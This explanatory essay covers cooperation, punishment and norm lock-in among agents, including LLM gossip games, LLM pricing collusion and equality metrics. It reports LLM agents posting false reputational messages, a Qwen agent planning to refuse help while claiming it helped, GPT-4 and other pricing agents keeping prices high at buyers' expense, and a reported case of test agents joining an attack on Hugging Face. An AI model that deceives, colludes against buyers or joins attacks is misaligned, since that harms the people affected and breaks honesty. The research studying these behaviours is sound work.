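| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 94% | 97% |
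| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 73% | 88% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 71% | 90% |

Gossip by recipients raised cooperation for every model, although Zhu and colleagues ran each setting only five times and some results varied widely between runs. When agents knew the game would last exactly 36 rounds, six of the eight models almost never helped, even with gossip. In a simulated market with six sellers and six buyers, reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11% to 99% with DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, and both buyers and sellers earned more.

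Zhu and colleagues also give a proof that gossip can sustain cooperation among self-interested agents. In the proof, donors help everyone except those reported for refusing, and recipients report truthfully. Agents alternate between the two roles, so a donor who keeps helping earns −1, 5, −1, 5 and so on. If each round counts w times as much as the one before, this is worth (5w − 1)/(1 − w²), which is positive when w is above one fifth. A donor who refuses earns nothing from then on.

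As written, this rule has the same flaw as image scoring. A donor who meets a reported defector is supposed to refuse, but the defector will then truthfully report the refusal, and the donor will lose all future help. The donor would do better to give up 1 point and help. Donors could avoid the problem by ignoring reports of justified refusals, as they would under simple standing. Free-text gossip can include this context, but a signal of 1 or 0 cannot. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with these signals, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents knew what the numbers meant, and several models still did worse even then.

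In the proof, recipients' messages don't affect their own payoffs, so they have no incentive to lie or to be honest. Some agents did post false messages. A Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating after the donor had refused, and a Qwen agent condemned a donor who had helped. In a version of the game where both players acted at once, reasoning models used a negative tone after 42.6% of defections and other models after 38.2%, so most defections drew no public criticism.

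To test deliberate deception, Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always refused to help, praised each other and made false accusations against the rest. With most models, the regular agents earned more than these two, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and gradually stopped helping the colluders. The test did not cover colluders that help often enough to seem credible.

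Letting donors describe their own actions did more damage, with cooperation falling in six of the eight models and collapsing in three. Llama's honesty rate equalled its cooperation rate, as it would if its agents claimed to have helped in every round. In one opening round, a Qwen agent reasoned that nobody had a record yet, so it could refuse to help, claim to have helped and probably escape punishment.

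## How do punishment and convention lock in poor outcomes?

A bad reputation deters defectors only if other agents act on it, by refusing to help them or by penalising them. Such threats can get a whole group to follow a rule, whatever the rule requires. Steady compliance therefore shows that agents lose by breaking the rule, but not that anyone benefits from following it. A group can keep obeying a useless or harmful rule because no member gains by stopping alone. This persistence of a poor outcome is called lock-in.

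### What threats can sustain

According to the folk theorem, patient players in a repeated game can use threats to sustain any pattern of play that gives each of them a higher average payoff than the lowest the others could force on them.

In the prisoner's dilemma that floor is 1 point, because a player who always defects gets at least 1. Mutual cooperation gives both players well over 1 point, but much worse arrangements also exceed the floor. Suppose Ann and Bob repeat a five-round cycle in which Bob always cooperates, while Ann cooperates in the first two rounds and defects in the last three. Ann averages 4.2 points and Bob averages 1.2, and the pair's cooperation rate is 70%. If either departs from the cycle, both defect from then on. Bob would then get only 1 point a round, so if each round counts 0.95 times as much as the one before, he never gains by departing. The threat is credible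 because permanent mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium. The theorem does not predict whether a pair will settle into this pattern or a better one.

### Punishing people who don't punish

Punishing defectors usually leaves the punisher worse off. It also benefits the whole group, so members who cooperate but leave the punishing to others can exploit those who punish (Henrich and Boyd, 2001). Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, studied a strategy that removes this advantage by also punishing people who don't punish. They found that it can keep any behaviour in place, whether or not the behaviour helps the group.

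For example, suppose ten traders have a rule that each must file a report every round. Each trader loses 1 point by filing, and nobody reads the reports. If a trader doesn't file, each of the other nine takes away 2/9 of a point, for a total loss of 2. Everyone would rather lose 1 point than 2, so everyone files, and the group loses 10 points a round with no benefit.

If an enforcer loses 0.1 points for each act of enforcement, a trader who files but declines to enforce would save 0.1 points and then lose 2, because declining also breaks the rule. Letting off a trader who declined breaks it too. A single instruction, to punish anyone who has broken any part of the rule, covers every further level of enforcement.

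While everyone complies, nobody has to punish, so enforcement doesn't reduce anyone's payoff. An observer would see ten traders with equal payoffs, perfect compliance and no conflict. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) uses this feature to explain how punishment survives. A cooperator's disadvantage against defectors stays the same however few defectors there are, but a punisher's disadvantage shrinks as there are fewer people to punish. A weak force, such as a slight tendency to copy the majority, can then sustain punishment. The same force would also stabilise a harmful norm, so it creates no general tendency towards cooperation.

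Gintis (2001), in *The Puzzle of Prosociality*, showed that a norm can be stable even if following it lowers both the individual's payoff and the group's. This goes beyond the example of the traders, who do better by filing than by refusing.

These results show only what can happen. They rely on members noticing who failed to punish, which is much harder than noticing who failed to file, so the argument is more worrying for groups that keep complete records of everyone's actions.

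### When people punish cooperators

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, tested whom people punish by running the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. In each round, the four members of a group got 20 tokens each and chose how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so contributors lost 0.6 on each token they gave, while the group gained 0.6. If all four gave everything, they each earned 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody gave anything. Groups played ten rounds without punishment and ten in which members could see the contributions and then pay 1 token to deduct 3 from another member.

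The table shows average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in seven of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Students in every city punished low contributors, but in some cities they were just as harsh on people who had given as much as they had or more, which Herrmann and colleagues called antisocial punishment. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions (rank correlation −0.90). Among groups that started at similar levels, each extra point of antisocial punishment went with 1.3 to 2.2 fewer tokens contributed per round, while each extra point of punishment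 for low contributors went with only about 0.5 more.

Revenge is a likely cause of antisocial punishment, since students tended to punish cooperators more after being punished in the previous round. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weaker rule of law and more tolerance of tax evasion and fare dodging, but these correlations come from only 16 cities and don't establish causation. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* reports that Gintis also linked low antisocial punishment to democracy, but it objects that China does not fit the pattern.

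Someone who counts punishments without recording who was punished can't tell enforcement of a cooperative norm from attacks on cooperators. Rewarding people for punishing makes the count even less useful. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025) reports an experiment with 950 people in which one player received $20 to keep or to split equally with another. In some conditions a third player could take away $5 or $10, and in some of those they earned a bonus for doing so. Paying the punishers undermined cooperation. They could collect the bonus whatever the first player did, so a first player who expected this had less reason to share.

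### Revenge and the price of cooperation

The students in the 16 cities did not know who had punished them, so they could only guess whom to punish in return. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, let people punish whoever had punished them. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups with no punishment.

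In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (2004 early draft), players who met new partners each round punished only 136 times out of a possible 1,080, and their targets retaliated in a quarter of those cases. The feuds between tit-for-tat players began with a mistake, but here much of the harm came from the prospect of a feud, which discouraged people from punishing at all.

*Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, however, reports that the possibility of counter-punishment did not lower cooperation in an experiment where players stayed together and could follow each other's conduct from round to round. Contributions and earnings depended mainly on whether the players could communicate.

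Punishment can increase cooperation without raising average payoffs. Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008), in *Winners don't punish*, had 104 students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with a 75% chance of another round after each one. A cooperator paid 1 unit to give the partner 2 in one version and 3 in the other. Some students could instead punish, paying 1 unit to take 4 from the partner. With this option, cooperation rose from 21.2% to 52.4% of moves in the first version and from 43.0% to 59.7% in the second, but average payoffs did not change significantly in either because the losses from punishment offset the gains from cooperation.

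The students who earned the most tended not to punish, and usually answered defection with defection, as tit-for-tat does. *When Punishment Pays* objects that the experiment's design made this result almost inevitable. A player in a pair can already hurt a defector by defecting, so punishment adds little, whereas defecting in a larger group also hurts the members who cooperated. The experiment clearly shows that more cooperation doesn't necessarily bring higher earnings, but it is weaker evidence against punishment in larger groups.

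Dreber and colleagues also allowed that punishment might pay in longer games, and in the same year Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton reported that it did in groups that played for 50 rounds. According to Bryner, in *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, players who could punish earned much more than those who could not, because they contributed more and rarely had to punish once free riders knew that others would do so. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* also found that punishment lowered earnings in the early rounds, before they rose steadily.

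*In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) tested whether this benefit survives revenge. It compared 30 groups of four people over 30 rounds. Ten groups had no punishment. Another ten had one chance to punish per round, and their identification numbers changed every round so that nobody could take revenge on a particular person. The other ten kept their numbers and could keep punishing each other within a round until nobody wanted to continue. The table gives averages per person for the last 15 rounds.

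| Treatment | Contribution | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.45 | 22.67 |
| Punishment without revenge | 14.76 | 27.69 |
| Punishment with revenge | 12.53 | 24.34 |

Punishment clearly raised earnings when nobody could retaliate. When people could retaliate, contributions stayed high, but earnings did not differ significantly from those without punishment, because some groups kept feuding. With only ten groups in each treatment, a moderate gain could have gone undetected.

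It is uncertain how much of this applies outside the laboratory. Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity*, argued that these experiments measure how willing people are to punish, but do not show that costly punishment sustains cooperation in real communities. He found no evidence that it does so in the small societies anthropologists have studied.

### Conventions that need no punishment

A group can also be stuck in a poor outcome when nobody threatens anybody. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, they get 4 points each. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0. A hunter who hunts hare gets 3, whatever the other does.

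In the stag hunt, it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to hunt stag and also for both to hunt hare, and both players prefer the first. But if your partner hunts stag with probability p, you can expect 4p points from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, so hare is the better choice when p is below 3/4. Two players who have always hunted hare have no reason to think p is higher than that, so they keep hunting hare.

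In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, worked out which convention a population is likely to have in the long run. In their models, agents usually make the best choice given what others have recently done, but occasionally choose at random. Over time, enough random choices will coincide to tip the population from one convention to another. A convention is stochastically stable if the population still follows it for a substantial share of the time when random choices become extremely rare.

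Suppose ten hunters each make the best reply to the whole group's choices in the previous round, but choose the wrong option 1% of the time. If everyone has been hunting stag, three mistakes in the same round cut the share of stag hunters to 70%, which makes hare the best choice. This happens about once in 9,000 rounds. The group returns to stag only if eight hunters choose it by mistake in the same round, which happens about once in 200 trillion rounds. The group therefore hunts hare nearly all of the time, although everyone would earn a third more from stag. Under the hare convention, all ten earn the same and nobody lets anyone down, so a measure of equality or conflict would not detect the problem.

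A group can take so long to reach the predicted long-run outcome that the prediction does not matter. With 100 hunters and the same error rate, it takes 26 simultaneous mistakes to leave the stag convention, so a group that started there would in practice stay. The prediction also depends on what causes mistakes. James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed in 1996 that if mistakes can be more common under one convention than another, the theory can predict either. For example, hunters who experiment more when they are doing badly might leave the hare convention more easily than the calculation implies.

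### Unequal bargains between labelled groups

Some conventions are good for one side and bad for the other. Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young (2001) simulated agents who meet in pairs to divide 100 points. Each demands 30, 50 or 70. If their demands total 100 or less, both agents get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Agents remember recent partners' demands and usually make the demand that would have earned the most against those demands.

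Axtell and colleagues then gave each agent one of two labels, which had no effect on what the agent could do, but agents could remember how partners with each label had behaved. In some runs, one group came to demand 70 from the other, whose members asked for 30. If blue agents always demand 70 from red agents, a red agent who asks for 50 gets nothing, so its best demand is 30. A blue agent who knows that red agents ask for 30 does best by demanding 70. This can happen without either group being stronger or disliking the other, and chance decides which group gains.

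The two agents still share all 100 points under this outcome, so total payoff does not reveal the inequality. The outcome is somewhat easier to upset than an equal split. A blue agent will lower its demand to 50 if more than 2/7 (about 29%) of the red agents it remembers asked for 50 instead of 30. Starting from an equal split, a red agent will lower its demand to 30 only if more than 40% of the blue agents it remembers demanded 70. Random changes therefore favour equality in the very long run. But if agents remember many past partners, or random demands are rare, the unequal convention can last longer than any period that matters to the people living under it.

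Cailin O'Connor, in *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), used models of this kind to argue that inequality between social categories such as gender or race can start without prejudice. She also describes how a group's size can affect which side does worse. If 10 red and 90 blue agents meet at random, 91% of a red agent's meetings are with blue agents, while 10% of a blue agent's are with red ones. Red agents therefore learn faster how to deal with the other group. If a low demand is the safer choice early on, red agents may settle on it before blue agents have adapted, and blue agents then learn to demand more. Under other payoffs, learning faster can be an advantage.

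In the models, arbitrary labels are enough to produce lasting inequality. We can't infer from them how much of any real inequality began this way, because real groups also differ in wealth, power and legal status.

### What can dislodge a norm

One way out is for enough people to change at the same time. Suppose some of the ten traders stop both filing and enforcing. If we leave out the small cost of enforcement, five who stop together each lose 1.11 points to the five remaining enforcers, which is still worse than filing. If six stop, each loses 0.89, so the others do better by joining them and the rule collapses. In the stag hunt, eight of the ten hunters would have to change together.

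People can organise such a change with conditional promises. In a model by Boyd, described in Scientific American, agents signal that they are ready to punish someone and act only if a quorum joins them. The traders could similarly each pledge to stop once five others have pledged. Similar promises helped to end footbinding in China, where parents had feared that a daughter with natural feet would never find a husband. From the late nineteenth century, families joined associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that the promises worked because they changed what families could expect from each other, and so removed the penalty for stopping.

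An outsider can also pay people to be the first to break a convention. If a sponsor compensates traders for what they lose by breaking the rule, and one more trader stops following it each round, the sponsor pays just over 6 points in total before the sixth trader stops without compensation. The group then saves 10 points every round. In the stag hunt, a sponsor could promise slightly more than 3 points to anyone who hunts stag alone. Stag is then the better choice whatever the partner does, so both hunt it and the sponsor pays nothing. But the sponsor has to know which convention is better, because similar payments could move a group to a worse one.

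Red agents could end their unequal bargain by asking for half often enough. But each time an agent does this, it gets nothing instead of 30 points, while all red agents share the later gain. This creates a social dilemma among the red agents, which a fund that repaid the lost 30 points would solve.

Individuals can escape a harmful norm on their own by moving to another group. A trader who values each round at 0.9 times the one before loses 10 points in total by filing for ever, and so gains by moving to a group without the rule if the move loses them fewer than 10 points. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) let people choose repeatedly between a group with punishment and a group without it. Most avoided punishment at first, but nearly all had moved to the group with punishment by the end, as its members came to earn more. People can compare groups in this way only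 if the groups have different norms, and migrants may bring their old norms with them. If six traders who still enforce the filing rule join four who have never had one, each of the four loses 1.33 points by refusing to file, so they start filing too.

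## When does cooperation among agents harm everyone else?

The rule about filing reports made all ten traders worse off. Other arrangements benefit everyone who follows them and harm only outsiders, whose losses don't appear in a log of moves. Wide cooperation can also be unsafe. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents under test had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

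### Two sellers and their buyers

The clearest numbers come from markets in which sellers keep prices high. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used a model that several later studies have kept. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. Suppose there are 100 buyers, who each buy one unit from either firm or buy nothing. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells:

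100 × x₁/(x₁ + x₂ + 1), where x₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) and x₂ = e^(4(2 − p₂))

The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. The competitive price, about 1.47, is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. The joint-profit price, about 1.92, is what a single owner of both firms would charge. Buyers' surplus is the value they get beyond what they pay, and it rises and falls with 25 × ln(x₁ + x₂ + 1). In the table, cooperation means charging the joint-profit price and defection means charging the competitive price.

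| Prices | Cooperation rate | Profits of the two firms | Buyers' loss compared with competitive prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1.47 | 0% | 22.3 and 22.3 | 0 |
| One 1.47, one 1.92 | 50% | 36.8 and 11.8 | 12.5 |
| Both 1.92 | 100% | 33.8 and 33.8 | 38.8 |

The profits come in the same order as the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, so each firm has the same reason to defect.

When both prices rise to 1.92, the number of people who buy falls from 94 to 73. Those 73 pay about 33 more in total, and the people who stop buying lose about 6. The firms gain only 23, because they lose their profit on 21 sales.

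The firms that charge 1.92 have the highest cooperation rate and the highest total payoff among the players, earn equal amounts, and avoid conflict. A designer who selected pricing agents on any of these measures could easily end up with a cartel. If money counts equally for everyone, the high price is about 16 worse than the competitive one. To prefer the high price, you would have to value a unit of profit about 1.7 times as much as a unit of buyers' surplus.

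### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple learning programs would find the high price without instructions to cooperate. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimates of how much each action will earn in the long run. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered the last price that each firm had charged. This gave it 225 possible situations and 3,375 estimates. After each round, it updated one estimate:

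new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate α determines how quickly new results replace old ones. The programs began by choosing prices at random, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. They could not communicate, and they started with no knowledge of the market.

Calvano and colleagues measured average profits on a scale from 0% (the competitive level) to 100% (the joint-profit level). Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the programs' average profits were between 70% and 90% on this scale. At 85%, each firm in the example above would earn about 32 a round instead of 22.3. When one program undercut the other, both charged lower prices for a while, then gradually returned to the high ones. Profits were still well above the competitive level with three or four sellers.

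These gains mostly disappeared when threats could not work. Programs without memory, which cannot punish a rival for its last price, gained little. Programs that gave each future round only 0.35 times the weight of the one before gained 16%. Part of that gain could come from the limited set of prices, since rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available one would produce a gain of about 12%.

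At typical settings, the programs' strategies took about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would be 97 years for a firm that changed its price every hour. Prices began to rise much earlier, but the slow learning still made the result less relevant to real businesses.

### Language models that set prices

A language model can set prices without this long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 in the same market for 300 rounds. Each copy received up to 100 past rounds of both firms' prices, along with its own sales and profits. It also wrote plans and insights for its next turn. The copies could not exchange messages and were not given the formula for demand.

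Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, both of which told the model to make long-run profit its top priority and to explore different strategies. The first also warned against actions that would undermine profitability, while the second allowed risky or aggressive experiments and said that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Neither prompt mentioned collusion or retaliation.

In 21 runs with each prompt, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The first brought profits close to the joint-profit level, and some prices exceeded even 1.92. The second led to an average price of 1.69 and an average profit of 28.6 for each firm, about halfway between the two benchmarks. The extra information in the second prompt does not explain the difference, because models given the first prompt also answered, when asked, that lower prices sell more.

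Fish and colleagues retested the first prompt in February 2026 with the more capable GPT-5.2, and prices averaged 1.79. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) found a weaker effect with DeepSeek-V3.1. The first prompt still led to higher prices than the second, and 76% of its runs ended above the competitive price. But the second prompt's average was below the competitive price, so these instructions do not raise prices with every model.

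Fish and colleagues also examined whether the models kept prices high to avoid a price war. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the GPT-4 models' plans mentioned price wars, but 221 of these were about avoiding one. About 60% of the 221 came from models given the first prompt. To test whether such plans affect prices, Fish and colleagues reran early rounds of the finished games, replacing the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised prices by an average of 0.039, while inserting plans to undercut lowered them by 0.038.

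This is good evidence that the plans influence prices, but the effect is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and joint-profit prices. The models' retaliation was also mild. With the first prompt, when a rival cut its price by 0.10, the model cut its own by only about 0.01 in the next round. If a seller cut its price permanently from 1.92 to 1.67, a response of this strength would eventually bring the rival's price down to about 1.87. The seller would then earn about 39 a round instead of 34. Undercutting would therefore still be profitable, although a large or sudden cut might provoke a harsher response.

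### Differences between sellers

In these experiments, the two sellers were usually copies of the same program with the same instructions. Real competitors are likely to use different software and data. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied these conditions in a similar market with sellers based on DeepSeek-R1. They made a seller patient or short-sighted by instructing it to maximise profit over a long or short period.

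| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| Two short-sighted models | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two models with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A patient model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
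| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

A short-sighted seller gives little weight to the price war that may follow if it undercuts its rival. A seller that cannot see its rival's past prices cannot tell whether its sales fell because of a price cut or for some other reason, so it cannot reliably punish undercutting. Models of different sizes still settled on a high price, with the larger model setting it and the smaller one following, but they took longer to do so than two models of equal size.

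The increase with three sellers is surprising because more competitors usually make collusion harder. It may partly result from using the competitive price as the benchmark. In the standard market, the joint-profit price is 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 54% above it with four. A larger percentage increase over the competitive price can therefore leave sellers further from the joint-profit price.

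Keppo et al. and Fish et al. disagree about whether telling models to value the future less affects prices. When Fish et al. told GPT-4 that earlier profit is always better than later profit, average prices barely changed, from 1.69 to 1.68. The results might differ because this instruction was vaguer than a specified time horizon, or because the studies used different models.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (October 2026) tested differences between model providers in markets with four sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four providers: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee ran 20 games of 200 rounds for each of 11 combinations of models. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the joint-profit price is 2.05. The table shows eight of the combinations, with profit gain measured as in the Q-learning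 study. The buyers' index is 1 at competitive prices and 0 at the joint-profit price.

| Models in the market | Average price | Profit gain | Buyers' index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | −0.19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 0.32 |
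| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 0.69 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 0.94 |

Mixing models did not reliably lower profits. Sellers gained 31% on average in mixed markets and 40% in single-model markets, but the difference was not statistically significant. Profits in the market with one of each model were clearly lower than the single-model average, but even this difference was significant in only one of two tests after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons. The effects of particular pairs are even less certain.

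Gemini always opened at 3.00, higher than any other model's average, and settled at a high price. Its partners could then charge slightly less and take more of the sales. In the market it shared with DeepSeek, the DeepSeek sellers gained 87% and the Gemini sellers 59%. Fish and colleagues had seen something similar when the two sellers used different prompts. The seller with the first prompt charged more, but its competitor earned more. A firm that investigators identify as having raised prices may therefore not have gained the most.

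The evidence Lee reviews from real markets also conflicts. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that profit margins on petrol in Germany rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay found that prices can rise for all sellers when only some adopt faster pricing technology.

Prices also depend on how a firm connects a model to its market. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, October 2026) used a harsher market, in which all buyers choose the cheapest product and the competitive price is close to the cost of production. Models that set one price per round, after seeing the full history of both sellers' prices, could keep prices high. Models that saw summaries of their own profits and chose a range of prices for the next 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price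 when they played each other. In some mixed markets, one model set a high price and the other regularly undercut it, but both still charged more than cost.

### Collusion or poor learning?

Sellers might charge high prices without colluding, for example because their pricing programs have not yet learned that undercutting pays. Calvano and colleagues therefore reserve "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing undercutting. They point to a 2008 experiment by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak in which Q-learning firms limited their output, which kept prices up. The firms limited output even more when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits, so the threat of punishment could not explain the result.

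Calvano and colleagues calculated how much more each of their pricing programs could earn by replying perfectly to the other's final strategy. At one typical setting, both programs were already playing a best reply in about half of the sessions, and on average a program lost only 0.2% by not doing so. The high prices are therefore unlikely to have come from serious mistakes at the end of training.

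Critics focus on how the programs reached those strategies. As Lee recounts, Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin (2023) and den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, showed that insufficient exploration can produce prices that look collusive. For example, a program might try a low price only when its rival's price is even lower, and wrongly estimate that undercutting is never profitable. John Asker and colleagues found that the outcome also depends on whether a program learns from the profits that other prices would have earned. A program that does this can learn that undercutting is profitable without trying it.

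Bichler and colleagues tested seven standard learning programs against each other in a market where the cheapest seller gets every sale. After 10 million rounds, 20 of the 21 pairings without a program called UCB had reached competitive prices. But two copies of UCB charged close to the highest price allowed. UCB learns only from its own profits and keeps no record of its rival's prices, so deliberate punishment is unlikely to explain the high prices. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

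The evidence about language models is also divided. The inserted plans in the GPT-4 experiment suggest that avoiding price wars helps keep prices up. But in Lee's markets, Claude sellers made much higher profits than DeepSeek sellers, even though they mentioned price wars in only 4% of their written plans and insights, compared with 53% for DeepSeek sellers. DeepSeek sellers may have had more price wars to write about. After the first 30 rounds, Claude sellers responded to a new undercut with a cut of their own only 18% of the time, which suggests that inertia kept many of their prices high.

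The cause matters to anyone trying to bring prices down, because better learning might correct a mistake but would not necessarily remove an effective threat. Buyers lose the same amount either way, which is why Keppo and colleagues judge sellers by their prices instead of their reasoning. In the market with four GPT sellers, buyers were harmed even though the sellers did not cooperate successfully. Prices drifted so high that the sellers earned less than they would have at competitive prices, and buyers were worse off than under a cartel. Anyone using profits alone to detect collusion would have missed this harm.

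### Platforms and sellers

Agents can also harm buyers when they make different kinds of decisions and don't compete with each other. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulated a shopping platform, six sellers and an AI agent that bought products for consumers. The platform chose how to rank and promote the products. Sellers could pay for a better position and write descriptions designed to influence the AI agent. The agent preferred products near the top of the list regardless of quality, as real language models do in tests.

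The platform and sellers each used Q-learning to increase their own profit. The table shows the change in buyers' surplus compared with a market where the platform ranked products by quality and sellers did not manipulate their descriptions. Affonso ran each condition 100 times, with 20,000 rounds per run.

| Who learned | Change in buyers' surplus |
|---|---|
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Platform only | −27.0% |
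| Both | −37.1% |

The separate effects add up to a 17.4% loss for buyers, but buyers lost more than twice that because each side made the other's strategy more effective. The platform put sellers who paid more near the top, where manipulative descriptions worked best. The worst product's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

Affonso calls this "vertical" collusion because the platform and sellers occupy different levels of the market. It does not meet the stricter definition that Calvano and colleagues use, since neither side punishes the other or needs to know what the other is doing. Competition authorities looking for an agreement would not find one. The shopping agent was a formula with fixed biases rather than a working language model, so the percentages are poor estimates of the losses in real markets.

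Sellers who learned alone helped buyers because the better sellers had higher profit margins and could afford to promote their products more. In a further test, Affonso fixed how much payments counted in the ranking, and the same was true at every level tested up to two thirds. Manipulation harmed buyers only when payments alone decided the ranking.

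## What do equality and fairness measures leave out?

Two firms in a cartel can earn equal profits at the expense of their buyers, but comparing the firms' profits leaves the buyers out. A fairness measure that includes everyone can also mislead, because agents can be equal when they are all doing badly.

### The equality index

Researchers who train agents in simulated worlds often measure fairness with an index based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, define it as:

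E = 1 − (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs) / (2N × total payoff)

N is the number of agents, Rᵢ is agent i's payoff, and the sum counts each pair of agents twice. If a defector gets 5 points and a cooperator gets 0, the sum is 10 and the total payoff is 5, so E = 1 − 10/(2 × 2 × 5) = 0.5. The table gives the index for four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma, including the earlier example in which Ann extorts Bob.

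| Outcome | Payoffs | Equality index | Total payoff | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | 3, 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Extortion | 3.73, 1.91 | 0.84 | 5.64 | 1.91 |
| A defector against a cooperator | 5, 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Mutual defection | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The equality index depends only on each agent's share of the total payoff, so it stays the same if everyone's payoff falls by half. Mutual defection scores higher on it than extortion, although Ann and Bob both earn more under extortion. A designer who selected pairs of agents for equality would choose the two defectors.

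Learning agents can reach equal but poor outcomes. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes two Q-learning agents that played a prisoner's dilemma under many learning settings. The agents earned nearly equal rewards both at settings where they always defected and at settings where they mostly cooperated. Their rewards differed widely only at settings near the boundaries between these patterns of play.

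Scores from different studies may not be comparable. If no payoff is negative, the lowest possible score is 1/N, which occurs when one agent takes everything. That is 0.5 for two agents and 0.1 for ten. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) replaces 2N with 2(N − 1), which makes the lowest score 0 for any group size. With this change, Ann and Bob score 0.68 instead of 0.84.

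Negative payoffs cause a more serious problem. If one agent has 5 points and another has −4, E is −3.5. If the second agent loses another half point, E drops to −8.5, because the total payoff has shrunk from 1 to 0.5. The index is undefined when the total is zero. Two agents with −5 and −1 points score 1.33, above the supposed maximum.

Gallego reports such scores from a simulated world where agents can lose points. Programs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote without feedback had an average equality score of −3.06, with individual results from −15.9 to 1. This average is hard to interpret because a few results with a total payoff close to zero can dominate it.

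### The levelling-down objection

Philosophers call a similar problem the levelling-down objection, a name from Derek Parfit's 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?* Suppose we take 1.82 points from Ann and throw them away. She and Bob then have 1.91 each, and the index rises from 0.84 to 1, although Bob has gained nothing. It seems that anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must accept that this is an improvement in one respect, even though it is better for nobody.

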